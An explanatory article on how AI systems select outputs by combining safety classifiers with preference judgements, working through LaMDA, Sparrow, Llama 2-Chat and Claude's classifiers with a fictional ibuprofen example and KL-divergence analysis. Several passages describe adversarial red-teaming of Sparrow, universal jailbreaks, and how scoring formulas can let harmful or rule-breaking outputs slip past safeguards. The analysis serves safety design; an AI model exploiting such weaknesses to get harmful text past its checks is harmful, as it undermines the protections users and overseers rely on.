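# Selecting language-model outputs on several properties at once

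## What does it mean to select outputs on two properties at once?

A language model can produce a different text each time it runs on the same prompt, and some of these texts are better than others. A system built around the model can therefore draw several outputs, score them, and return one that scores well. Developers select outputs to keep false or harmful text from users, to raise the quality of answers, and to collect good examples for training.

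Joint selection means choosing outputs by two or more properties together. Selecting on one property is often not enough, because an answer to a medical question, for example, should state nothing false, should not lead the reader into harm, and should still be worth reading. Joint selection usually combines a classifier, which tests whether an output has a property, with a preference judgement, which ranks outputs by overall quality.

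### A distribution over outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the probability of a sequence as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For a fixed prompt *x*, the same product gives a probability π(*y* | *x*) for each continuation *y*. These probabilities, before any selection, form the base distribution. The base distribution also depends on the sampling settings. For instance, lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely, which changes how often each output appears.

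A real base distribution covers far more texts than anyone could list. An invented case with five possible outputs keeps the arithmetic in view. A user asks whether ibuprofen can be taken with blood-pressure tablets, and the model answers as follows (the numbers and descriptions are fictional and offer no medical guidance):

| Output | Description | Probability | Factual | Harmless | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
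| A | Correct, careful and detailed | 0.20 | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | True, but without a needed warning | 0.15 | yes | no | 0.8 |
| C | False and harmful | 0.25 | no | no | 0.7 |
| D | False on an innocuous detail | 0.10 | no | yes | 0.6 |
| E | Vague, with nothing false or harmful | 0.30 | yes | yes | 0.2 |

Factuality means that an output states nothing false. Harmlessness means that it neither helps cause nor itself constitutes a harm named in a stated policy. Every sentence of B is true, but B is not harmless because it omits a warning, and a user who never sees that warning may come to harm. D is not factual because it gets a trivial point wrong, such as the year the drug reached the market, but the error harms no one. E passes both tests because it makes almost no specific claims. The last column shows overall quality, and the judge in this example always prefers the output with the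 higher figure.

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.65 that the model's output is factual (A, B and E), 0.60 that it is harmless (A, D and E), and 0.50 that it is both (A and E).

### Classifiers, thresholds and their errors

A classifier is a model that scores how likely an output is to have a given property. The classifier in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) takes a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the exchange is harmful. The developer sets a threshold, the score at which an output stops being accepted. A filter is the rule that rejects every output on the wrong side of the threshold, and the acceptance rate is the probability that one sampled output passes. The acceptance rate in the ibuprofen example is 0.50 with error-free filters for falsehood and harm.

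Real classifiers make two kinds of error. For a classifier that detects bad outputs, a false negative is a bad output accepted and a false positive is a good output rejected. A harm classifier produces a false negative if it accepts B and a false positive if it rejects A, perhaps because A's warning mentions dangerous side effects. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, which reduces false negatives and increases false positives.

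A false negative, a bad output that the filter accepts, can reach the user, whereas a false positive may only require sampling the model again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) relied on this difference in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, when they filtered story continuations for injuries to characters. They rejected anything that scored above roughly 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lost about a quarter of the harmless continuations as a result.

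However, drawing another output is an easy remedy only if false positives fall more or less evenly on good outputs. If a classifier rejects A because of some feature of A, it will do so every time the model produces A. With both filters in place, E is then the only output left, so every user who gets an answer gets a vague one.

### Preference judgements and reward models

A preference judgement is a human's or a model's choice of the best of two or more outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. People could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. In their 2019 experiments with text, Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four outputs, since someone who has already read the prompt can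 judge more candidates with little extra work. Preference judgements can also compare two systems. The preference rate is how often judges prefer one system's outputs to the other's, with ties counted as half, so 50% means no difference.

People cannot compare every output of a system in use. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from a collection of preference judgements to give each output a score. Most of them connect scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

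P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂ | *x*) = e^{r(x, y₁)} / (e^{r(x, y₁)} + e^{r(x, y₂)}) = σ(r(*x*, *y*₁) − r(*x*, *y*₂))

Here r is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula predicts an even split when scores are equal. With a gap of 1, it predicts that the higher-scoring output wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because they thought human raters would still make some errors when one option is plainly better, whereas the formula's error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. The judge in the ibuprofen example is far more consistent than either version predicts. If the quality column held Bradley–Terry scores, A would beat B in only 52% of comparisons.

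The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every output for a prompt would not change any predicted choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A reward model can therefore rank the candidates for a prompt, but its scale has no natural zero and no point at which an answer becomes true or safe. If every candidate is harmful, the one with the highest score is harmful too.

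### From scores to a returned output

The simplest way to use a reward model in selection is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and returning the one with the highest score. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. He contrasts it with rejection sampling, a training method in which developers fine-tune the model on the outputs they selected. The name causes some confusion because in statistics, and in much of the work on filters, rejection sampling means drawing samples until one passes a test, with no training.

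Suppose the system in the example draws the four outputs C, E, B and E. Best-of-four on quality alone returns B, the answer without its warning. A filter for falsehood removes C, which doesn't change the result. Adding a filter for harm removes B too, leaving only the two copies of E. This prevents a harm, but the user receives a vague answer of much lower quality.

Sometimes no sampled output passes the filter. The chance that four draws include neither A nor E is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the system needs a fallback for those cases. In the story experiment, Ziegler and colleagues returned nothing after 100 rejected draws. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which applies its filter at each step while the model is still writing, falls back on the failed candidate with the best safety score. The user then always gets a text, but whenever the fallback is used, part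 of that text has failed the filter.

### Why pair a classifier with comparisons?

If the judge weighed truth and harm along with everything else, and the system returned its top choice, selection would be simpler, but a strength in one respect could make up for a failing in another. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on preference data, lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, and the psychology and culture of the annotators. In the ibuprofen example, the judge ranks C above E even though C is false and harmful, whereas a filter removes C regardless of how well it reads.

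Filters suit properties with a clear threshold, because people can write the threshold down and label examples by it. For the injury classifier, the written rule required a new injury, at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, that had begun by the end of the passage. Two people used this rule to label each of 100,033 ordinary passages and disagreed on 391 of them, or 0.39%. The rate is low partly because only 2.4% of the passages contained an injury. Two labellers who answered "no" every time would have agreed perfectly, and 391 disagreements are less negligible relative to 2,447 injuries. On passages that people had written to fool the classifier, disagreement rose to 10.2%. When two labellers disagree, a third person can still use the written rule to decide.

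A program can check some properties. Liu and colleagues describe training on mathematics and code in which a checker marks each answer 0 or 1, and they caution that these marks capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out helpfulness, tone and style. Factuality and harmlessness are harder to check than a sum, but they can also be marked 0 or 1. For example, whether B is harmful has a yes-or-no answer once the policy specifies which warnings it requires.

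Overall quality has no comparable bar. One rater may give seven out of ten to an output that another gives five. Early in their 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores, while experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful for training. An experiment with eight raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also suggests that people are more consistent when making comparisons. To make the test fair, the researchers converted each person's direct ratings into implied comparisons, and agreement between raters ranged from 0.7 to 1.0. When the raters compared two captioned images directly, most of them agreed completely.

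Model judges show a similar pattern. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, judges that saw two responses side by side identified the preferred one more accurately than judges that scored each response alone, with gains of up to 18%. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that model judges' absolute scores shift with the language of the text, while their accuracy on pairs stays high. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which measures the difference most directly, two model judges assessed six candidate pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. The two judges' verdicts correlated at .71 when they compared candidates and at .36 when they scored two attributes of each candidate separately. By the paper's estimate, separate scoring would need about seven judge calls per candidate to match the reliability of comparison with 1.6.

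The advantage does not always hold. In that experiment, separate scores for quality correlated at .59 among outputs of one model, well above the figure for the other attributes. A comparison also discards information because it records narrow and overwhelming wins in the same way. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) offers this as a possible reason why, in two of the three models it tried, evaluators built to predict absolute scores did better than those built to predict preferences.

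Judges still disagree sometimes when they compare outputs. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers judged sets of four continuations themselves and chose the same one about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, though four similar texts from one model are hard to choose between. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a model judge and a human annotator picked the same winner in 88 to 93% of the pairs that neither of them called a tie. Most of their disagreement was about whether a pair had a winner, which does little damage to selection because two outputs that close are nearly interchangeable.

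The classifiers and the judge are therefore worth combining mainly because each makes up for what the other lacks, and less because comparisons are accurate. The classifiers reject B, C and D but can't distinguish A from E, which the judge ranks far below A. The judge alone would return C if no other sampled output ranked higher.

What the user in the example receives still depends on the selection rule. One rule returns the first output that passes both filters, another returns the best of several that pass, and a third adds the scores together and filters nothing. Each rule turns the base distribution into a different selected distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outputs that the system returns. This raises the questions of which rule a system should use, what the selected distribution looks like, and how far it has moved from the base, which KL divergence measures in nats.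 Another question is how to measure the results. Outside an invented example, developers have no table of probabilities and true properties, so they have to estimate the quality and failure rate of the selected outputs from a limited number of samples, scored by classifiers and judges that are sometimes wrong.

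## How do systems combine a classifier with a preference judgement?

A combination rule uses the scores that classifiers and a judge give each candidate to determine which candidate, if any, the user receives. The rules differ mainly in whether a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. Three dialogue systems from 2022 and 2023, all with published formulas, show the main options: Google's LaMDA, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Far stronger models have since replaced them, but the arithmetic of combining scores has not changed.

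### Filtering, then ranking

The simplest rule removes every candidate that fails the classifier and returns the best of the rest:

return the *y* with the highest Q(*y*) among the candidates with S(*y*) ≥ *t*

Here S is the classifier's score, *t* is the threshold and Q is the quality score. LaMDA follows this rule, as Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues explain in *LaMDA* (2022). The model drafts several responses, drops those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the others by

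Q = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's own estimate of how likely human raters are to give the response that label. A sensible response makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A specific response fits this conversation but would not fit most others. An interesting response is likely to catch someone's attention or make them curious.

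The score runs from 0 to 5, and its weights determine how far being specific and interesting can make up for a risk of nonsense. A reply of "OK" that is certain to be sensible but is neither specific nor interesting scores 3. A reply with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 3.1 and ranks higher, despite a 30% chance that raters would think it makes no sense. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness a weight of three because this worked well for all their metrics. They did not rank on sensibleness alone because that favours short, generic replies. The earlier GenericBot, which answered "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement, scored 70% on sensibleness.

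LaMDA's quality score comes from labels on single responses, so it is not strictly a preference judgement. Five crowdworkers labelled each response, and a label counted if at least three said yes. A reward model trained on comparisons could replace that score in the rule without any other change.

Raters checked each response against a list of safety objectives, such as avoiding medical advice, slurs and conspiracy theories. A response was labelled safe only if, for each objective, at least two of three raters saw no violation. The classifier learned a single score for all the objectives, which Thoppilan and colleagues call a key limitation because developers cannot separate the objectives or weight them differently. Developers can still move the threshold, and the paper suggests that applications with different risks could use different thresholds.

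Raters judged the fine-tuned LaMDA better than the original model on every metric, although its responses were still less safe than those written by crowdworkers. Selection can account for only part of the improvement, because the developers also fine-tuned the model on dialogue that the same classifiers had filtered.

The weakness of filtering is its threshold. If the classifier threshold is 0.80, filtering rejects a candidate that scores 0.79, however good it is, but lets a candidate that scores 0.81 beat one that scores 0.99 if its quality is slightly higher.

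### Multiplying the scores

Sparrow multiplies a preference score by a rule-following score instead of applying a threshold, so a candidate needs to do reasonably well on both. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained two further models to score its responses (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). The preference model learned from raters who picked the best of several responses. The rule model takes a dialogue and a written rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule.

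To answer a user, Sparrow drafts four responses directly. It then writes two search queries, retrieves two results for each from Google, and drafts one response from each of the four results. The system scores all eight drafts and shows the user the one with the highest combined score. The same step therefore chooses the wording and decides whether the answer comes with evidence. The combined score is

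R = σ(*r* − *r̄*) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^{1/n}

where *r* is the candidate's preference score, *r̄* is the average preference score on a validation set, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the candidate follows rule *i*. The first factor has the Bradley–Terry form, so it estimates how often raters would prefer the candidate to an average response. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

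The *n*-th root removes most of the penalty that the product would otherwise give a candidate for breaking one rule. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow with 23 rules but do not specify *n* in the formula. Suppose all 23 enter the product, and a candidate follows one rule with probability 0.01 and the other 22 with certainty. The second factor is then 0.01^{1/23}, or about 0.82, so an almost certain violation lowers the candidate's score by only about 18%.

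A response that breaks a rule can therefore still win if raters like it enough. A response of average quality that breaks no rule scores 0.50. The rule-breaking response scores higher once its first factor exceeds 0.61, which means that raters would prefer it to an average response in 61% of comparisons. The response that breaks no rule is certain to score higher only if its own first factor is above 0.82, because the first factor of the rule-breaking response cannot exceed 1.

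Taking logarithms shows where the leniency comes from:

log R = log σ(*r* − *r̄*) + (1/n)(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Each rule has a weight of 1/*n*, so each added rule reduces the penalty for violating the existing ones. With five rules, a probability of 0.01 on one rule would multiply the score by 0.40, instead of 0.82 with 23 rules. With 23 rules, one rule can halve the score only if its probability falls to about one in eight million. Some violations lower the score more because the rules overlap. A hateful insult may break the rules against insults, identity attacks and harassment at once, and three probabilities of 0.01 multiply the score by 0.55, whereas financial advice probably breaks only the rule that names it.

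The root does stop small doubts about many rules from outweighing quality. Without it, a harmless response with a probability of 0.97 on each of 23 rules would keep only half its score. Using the lowest of the 23 probabilities avoids the faults of both methods, since it gives 0.97 to the harmless response and 0.01 to the rule-breaker. Glaese and colleagues did the equivalent when they tested how well the rule model detected any violation, taking the highest violation probability across the rules. This score ranked a dialogue with a violation above one without in 85% of random pairs, against 77% for a classifier trained on a single general label.

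Separate rules also made the human labels more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke a general rule against harmful statements. This supports using many rules, even though averaging over them weakens each one.

Glaese and colleagues tested the finished system for response quality and resistance to misuse. In the quality test, raters chose between its response and those of two versions of Chinchilla guided only by a written prompt, one that always searched and one that never did. In the misuse test, each participant received a rule, tried to talk the system into breaking it, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The version with both reinforcement learning and reranking of eight drafts did best on both tests, and broke the targeted rule in 8% of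 the adversarial conversations.

Reranking improved the preference rate of every version, whether or not it had further training. It also helped with evidence: raters found the trained model's cited answers plausible and supported in 68% of 297 cases when it chose between two drafts, and in 78% of 220 cases when it chose among eight.

Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest that Sparrow often found convincing search results for medical or financial answers, and that concern for raters' well-being limited the data on some rules. They also note that many raters who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly picked responses that broke them. If so, the preference score partly rewards the violations that the rule score is meant to prevent, and an 18% penalty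 is unlikely to offset this.

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum is the most familiar way to combine scores:

R = *w*₁ × quality + *w*₂ × P(factual) + *w*₃ × P(harmless)

The weights determine how large a gain in one score must be to offset a loss in another. If quality and harmlessness have equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in quality offsets a loss of 0.1 in the probability that the output is harmless.

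Sparrow uses a sum of this kind during training. Its reward for each response is the preference score plus the mean of the rule scores, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. The preference and rule scores are on different scales, so Glaese and colleagues subtract a running average from each score and divide by its standard deviation before adding them.

This normalisation determines how much a rule violation lowers the reward. Breaking one of 23 rules with near certainty lowers the mean rule score by 0.043. If the mean rule score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across recent responses, the violation lowers the reward by 2.2. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the same violation lowers it by 0.43, and a much smaller gain in preference makes up for it. The penalty therefore depends on how much the model's recent responses happened to vary, when it should depend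 on how bad the violation is.

Leaving out the rule score has a larger effect. Glaese and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, with search and reranking switched off. After training on the preference reward alone, raters preferred the model's responses to those of the prompted Chinchilla much more often, but the model also broke the rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial questions to the training prompts. Using both reduced violations the most, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting model to the prompted one.

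The experiment was about training, but best-of-n selection on a preference score favours the same responses as the reward does, so it probably changes the violation rate in the same direction.

### Switching between two reward models

Meta's developers used two reward models and a rule for choosing which of them applies. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give the combined score as

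R = R_safety if the prompt has a safety tag or R_safety < 0.15

R = R_helpfulness otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might lead the model to an unsafe response. For these prompts, the formula uses only the safety score. For all others, it uses the helpfulness score unless the safety score is below 0.15. Meta used this formula as a reward in reinforcement learning, together with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the formula could also rank a set of candidates.

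Both reward models learned from comparisons, so a preference-trained model serves as the classifier here. Touvron and colleagues trained two models because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to learn both. The accuracy figures support this choice, especially for helpfulness. On helpfulness test pairs where annotators thought one response was significantly better, the helpfulness model identified the better response 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On safety test pairs with the same rating, the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%. Meta also excluded from the safety data any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the safety model could not learn from such pairs to trade safety for quality.

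The cut-off of 0.15 is lenient. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it (recall). For every 100 unsafe responses, 45 would pass, and about 7 safe responses would fall below the cut-off. If the prompt has no tag, those 45 are scored for helpfulness alone. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where unsafe responses are rarer than in a test set designed to provoke them.

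Another problem is that the formula compares some candidates' safety scores with other candidates' helpfulness scores, which measure different things. Suppose the prompt has no tag and one candidate has a safety score of 0.14. This is below the cut-off, so its combined score is also 0.14. Another candidate is perfectly safe but hardly helpful, so its combined score is its helpfulness score of 0.05, and the unsafe candidate ranks higher. Touvron and colleagues rescale the combined score before using it, but this doesn't change the ranking.

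Tagged prompts have the opposite problem. Helpfulness doesn't count for them, so a careful, detailed answer has no advantage over a vague one with the same safety score.

### Returning nothing

A system can also abstain, using a fallback when its best candidate scores below a minimum. The minimum may apply to the quality score as well as the classifier's score, because a filter can leave only a harmless but useless candidate. An honest "I can't answer that" may then serve the user better.

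Setting a minimum on a preference score is awkward because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Glaese and colleagues partly solved this by letting raters mark all the options in a comparison as bad. In training, they treated such cases as wins for an imaginary extra option with a score of 0. This gives negative scores some absolute meaning, so a system could decline to answer when all its candidates score below zero. But the average score is also roughly zero, so a system that drew only one response and used this minimum might decline about half the time.

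Sparrow shows a source only when the draft it selects includes one, which is a milder form of abstention. Raters agreed with its choice of whether to show one in about 90% of 631 cases. In 7% of cases, they had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading the answer.

Abstaining can be mistaken for success. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent that always says it cannot answer is perfectly harmless but not very useful. An occasional missing story was tolerable for the filtered story generator, which returned nothing after 100 rejected drafts, but someone who gets no answer to a question about medicines may turn to a worse source.

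### One set of candidates under every rule

Suppose a system draws four answers to the ibuprofen question and gets B, C, D and E. The careful answer, A, is missing, which happens in 41% of sets of four. The table gives invented classifier scores for each answer and the result of each formula.

| Output | P(factual) | P(harmless) | Quality | Product | Weighted sum | Switch, no tag | Switch, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
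| B (no warning) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.8 | **0.43** | 0.63 | **0.80** | 0.30 |
| C (false, harmful) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D (innocuous error) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.36 | **0.68** | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| E (vague) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 | **0.95** |

The product multiplies quality by the geometric mean of the two classifier scores, following Sparrow. The weighted sum uses weights of 0.4 for quality, 0.2 for factuality and 0.4 for harmlessness. The switch follows Llama 2, using the harmlessness score as the safety score and a cut-off of 0.15.

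Filtering at 0.5 on both classifiers leaves only E, the vague answer. The product returns B, the answer without its warning, because B's quality outweighs its low harmlessness score. The weighted sum returns D, which has a trivial error. The switch returns B if the prompt has no safety tag and E if it has one. A system that filters and also requires a quality of at least 0.5 returns nothing.

Small changes in the design matter as much as the choice of formula. If a developer who wants fewer false answers moves a tenth of the weight from harmlessness to factuality, B gets the highest weighted sum, although it is harmful. If the developer adds 21 more rules that every candidate follows, Sparrow's formula gives B 0.76, C 0.60, D 0.57 and E 0.20. C, which is both false and harmful, now ranks above D and E.

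If the system had drawn A, with scores of 0.95 for factuality, 0.90 for harmlessness and 0.9 for quality, every rule would have returned it except the switch on a tagged prompt, where E still wins by 0.05. The rules disagree mostly when no candidate scores well on every property.

### A hard bar or a weighted score?

The argument for a hard bar is that high quality can never make up for a violation. This matters because users are most likely to follow a harmful answer when it is attractive. A bar is also easier to check, because developers can state it before they see any candidates and can trace each rejection to a single score.

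Supporters of weighted scores can object that a threshold treats candidates with nearly identical classifier scores very differently. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate scoring 0.49 is rejected, while one scoring 0.51 competes on equal terms with one scoring 0.99. A weighted score avoids this abrupt cutoff and always selects a candidate, even when none would pass the threshold.

Expected cost offers a more general argument for weighting. If the classifier's score *h* is the true probability that an output is harmless, and a harm is as bad as losing λ units of quality, the best candidate is the one with the highest value of

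quality − λ × (1 − *h*)

Among the four candidates, this picks B when λ is below one third, D when it is between one third and 8, and E when it is above 8. A filter on harm behaves much like a very large λ, where quality decides only among candidates that are about equally safe. On this view, the two sides disagree about how large λ is, and a threshold is a rough substitute for working out its value.

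However, the argument depends on accurate probabilities, which classifiers often fail to provide. If a harm is severe enough that λ is 10,000, the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 0.01% risk is worth 9 units of quality, far more than the whole quality scale in the example. Few classifiers can reliably tell such risks apart. A bar requires less from the classifier, which only has to place bad outputs on one side of the threshold and good ones on the other.

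A weighted score always returns a candidate, which can be a disadvantage. If all four draws are C, the weighted sum returns C. Developers can fix this by giving the fallback a score and returning it whenever no candidate scores higher. A weighted system can then abstain too, so the possibility of an empty result is a weak reason to choose one design over the other.

For severe harms that a written policy can define, a hard bar seems better because nobody has to assign the harm a weight or trust small probabilities. Weights suit milder faults. A system might bar answers that omit a necessary warning but only lower the score of one that gets a launch date wrong. It would then return D from the four candidates, which many users would find more useful than E. LaMDA's design is similar, with a bar for safety and weights for the different aspects of quality.

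### Classifiers beside current models

LaMDA and Sparrow choose among several drafts, whereas Anthropic's recent safeguards for its Claude models filter a single draft and return a refusal if it is blocked. The safeguards also separate the two kinds of judgement further. Training on preferences shapes the model before anyone uses it, and classifiers then examine each exchange and block the ones they flag. The classifiers mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

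The main drawback for users is that classifiers can refuse harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the classifiers processed live requests but their decisions did not reach users. They flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with a reported 0.38% for the earlier system. Some of the flagged queries may have been attempts at misuse, so harmless flagged queries made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The figures come from the developer and depend on which harms the classifiers look for, so they give little idea of how often a filter for false statements would reject an answer.

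The other drawback is the extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated this for the earlier system by counting the tokens that each classifier would read and write for 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Classifiers that reason in words before giving a verdict write tokens for every exchange, while the trained output classifier writes none because it produces a score directly.

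The newer system saves computing by working in two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it runs, checks all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of all queries, so the second stage clears all but about one in 110 of those it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts the relative computing overhead at 3.5%, measured against the previous generation of classifiers, not against the computing needed to run Claude.

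LaMDA and Sparrow both reduce the computation needed for scoring by reusing all or part of the model that writes the responses. LaMDA rates its own drafts by processing a few extra tokens after each one. Sparrow's scoring models share 64 of their 80 layers with the model that writes the responses. In both systems, generating the extra drafts takes more computation than scoring them. Sparrow, for example, generates eight responses for each one it shows.

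Extra drafts are more useful the more often a single draft fails. When violations are as rare as in the Claude traffic, one draft and an occasional refusal are enough. In the ibuprofen example, 40% of the model's answers are harmful, so a perfect harm filter would refuse 40% of the time with one draft. With four drafts, it would refuse only the 2.6% of the time when all four were harmful.

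## What distribution of outputs does joint selection produce?

A system that samples until an output passes two error-free filters, one for falsehood and one for harm, answers the ibuprofen question with A 40% of the time and with E 60% of the time. To see where these figures come from, let *b*₁(*y*) be 1 if output *y* passes the first filter and 0 if it fails, and define *b*₂(*y*) in the same way for the second. The joint acceptance rate is the total base probability of the outputs that pass both:

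Z = Σ π(*y* | *x*) *b*₁(*y*) *b*₂(*y*)

The system returns *y* on its *k*-th draw if the first *k* − 1 draws fail and the next one is *y*. For an output that passes, this has probability (1 − Z)^{k−1} π(*y* | *x*). Adding up over every *k* gives a geometric series that sums to 1/Z, so the selected distribution is

p(*y* | *x*) = π(*y* | *x*) *b*₁(*y*) *b*₂(*y*) / Z

The filters remove the outputs that fail and scale up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) describe the result as the base distribution conditioned on passing in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. In the example, Z is 0.50, so the probabilities of A and E double from 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.40 and 0.60.

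The ratio of A to E stays at two to three, however strictly the filters screen the other outputs. Limiting the number of draws doesn't change it either. With at most four draws, the system returns nothing 6% of the time and returns A or E the other 94%, in the same ratio.

The formula describes the outputs that the filters accept, which are not always true or safe. If a harm classifier wrongly accepts B, then *b*₂ is 1 for B, and B stays in the selected distribution.

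The two filters give the same result in either order, because *b*₁ × *b*₂ equals *b*₂ × *b*₁, but the order affects how much computation they take. The factuality filter checks only 60% of the drafts if the harm filter runs first, and the harm filter checks 65% if the factuality filter runs first. If checking a draft for harm takes 1 unit of compute and checking its facts takes 10, running the harm filter first takes 7 units per draft on average, and running it second takes 10.65.

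### How far filtering moves the distribution

The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the base is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much selection raised their probability:

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(*y* | *x*) log( p(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*) )

Filtering multiplies the probability of every surviving output by 1/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. The log ratio of new to old probability is therefore the same for all surviving outputs, and the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is −log Z, or 0.69 nats when Z = 0.50. Stricter filters increase the divergence slowly. Each halving of Z adds another 0.69 nats, while the average number of draws per accepted output, 1/Z, doubles.

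The cost of two filters splits into the cost of the first and the cost of the second given the first. The factuality filter accepts 0.65 of the base distribution, and the harm filter accepts 0.50/0.65, or 77%, of what remains:

−log 0.65 − log 0.77 = 0.43 + 0.26 = 0.69 nats

If the harm filter is applied first, the same total splits into 0.51 and 0.18 nats. The harm filter therefore accounts for 0.26 nats in one order and 0.51 in the other, and neither figure is more correct. The second term depends on how much the two properties overlap, so the total can't be calculated from the filters' separate acceptance rates alone.

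Many other distributions also contain only outputs that pass. A system could always return A, for instance. Filtering is special because it moves the base distribution less than any of these alternatives. If *c* is any distribution over passing outputs, then

KL(c ‖ π) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The first term is zero only when *c* is the filtered distribution, and the second, −log Z, is unavoidable. Always returning A gives a total divergence of 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61 nats. This decomposition is a form of the Pythagorean identity in information theory, so called because the divergences add like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle.

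An experiment in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows why closeness to the base model matters. It compared several ways of training GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". One method rewarded the model for producing the most probable text that earned that label. All 10,000 samples from the resulting model met the requirement, but every one was the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

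Filtering can still lower quality when the KL divergence is small. In the ibuprofen example, the judge would prefer the filtered system's answer to an unfiltered one in only 45% of comparisons, because filtering doubled the frequency of E, the answer the judge ranks lowest.

### Filtering whole outputs, words or a different model

The conditioning formula holds only if the filter accepts or rejects finished outputs drawn from the base distribution. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that rejects any text containing the word "bad". Blocking the word whenever the model is about to write it also guarantees that the word never appears, but it produces a different distribution.

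Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Yes" and half with "Perhaps", and a forbidden word follows 90% of the time after "Yes" and 10% of the time after "Perhaps". If we discard every answer that contains the word, the remaining "Yes" answers make up 5% of the original total and the remaining "Perhaps" answers make up 45%, so 10% of the returned answers begin with "Yes". If we instead block the word during generation, the share stays at 50%, because the model has already written "Yes" and has to continue with something it would rarely have written.

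Fine-tuning on filtered outputs does not reproduce the distribution exactly either. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so a fine-tuned model can still write the forbidden word. Kim and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose a model writes a hard puzzle and then a guess at the solution, and a filter keeps only the outputs with correct guesses. A second model that wrote only those filtered outputs, one token at a time, could never write a puzzle that has no solution, so its probabilities could be used to tell which puzzles are solvable. If P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, no model that runs in a reasonable time can do this in every case. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many ordinary filters may be far easier to imitate. Kim and colleagues go beyond the theorem in their view that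 a system has to check outputs after the model has written them if it is meant to satisfy a requirement every time and stay close to the filtered distribution.

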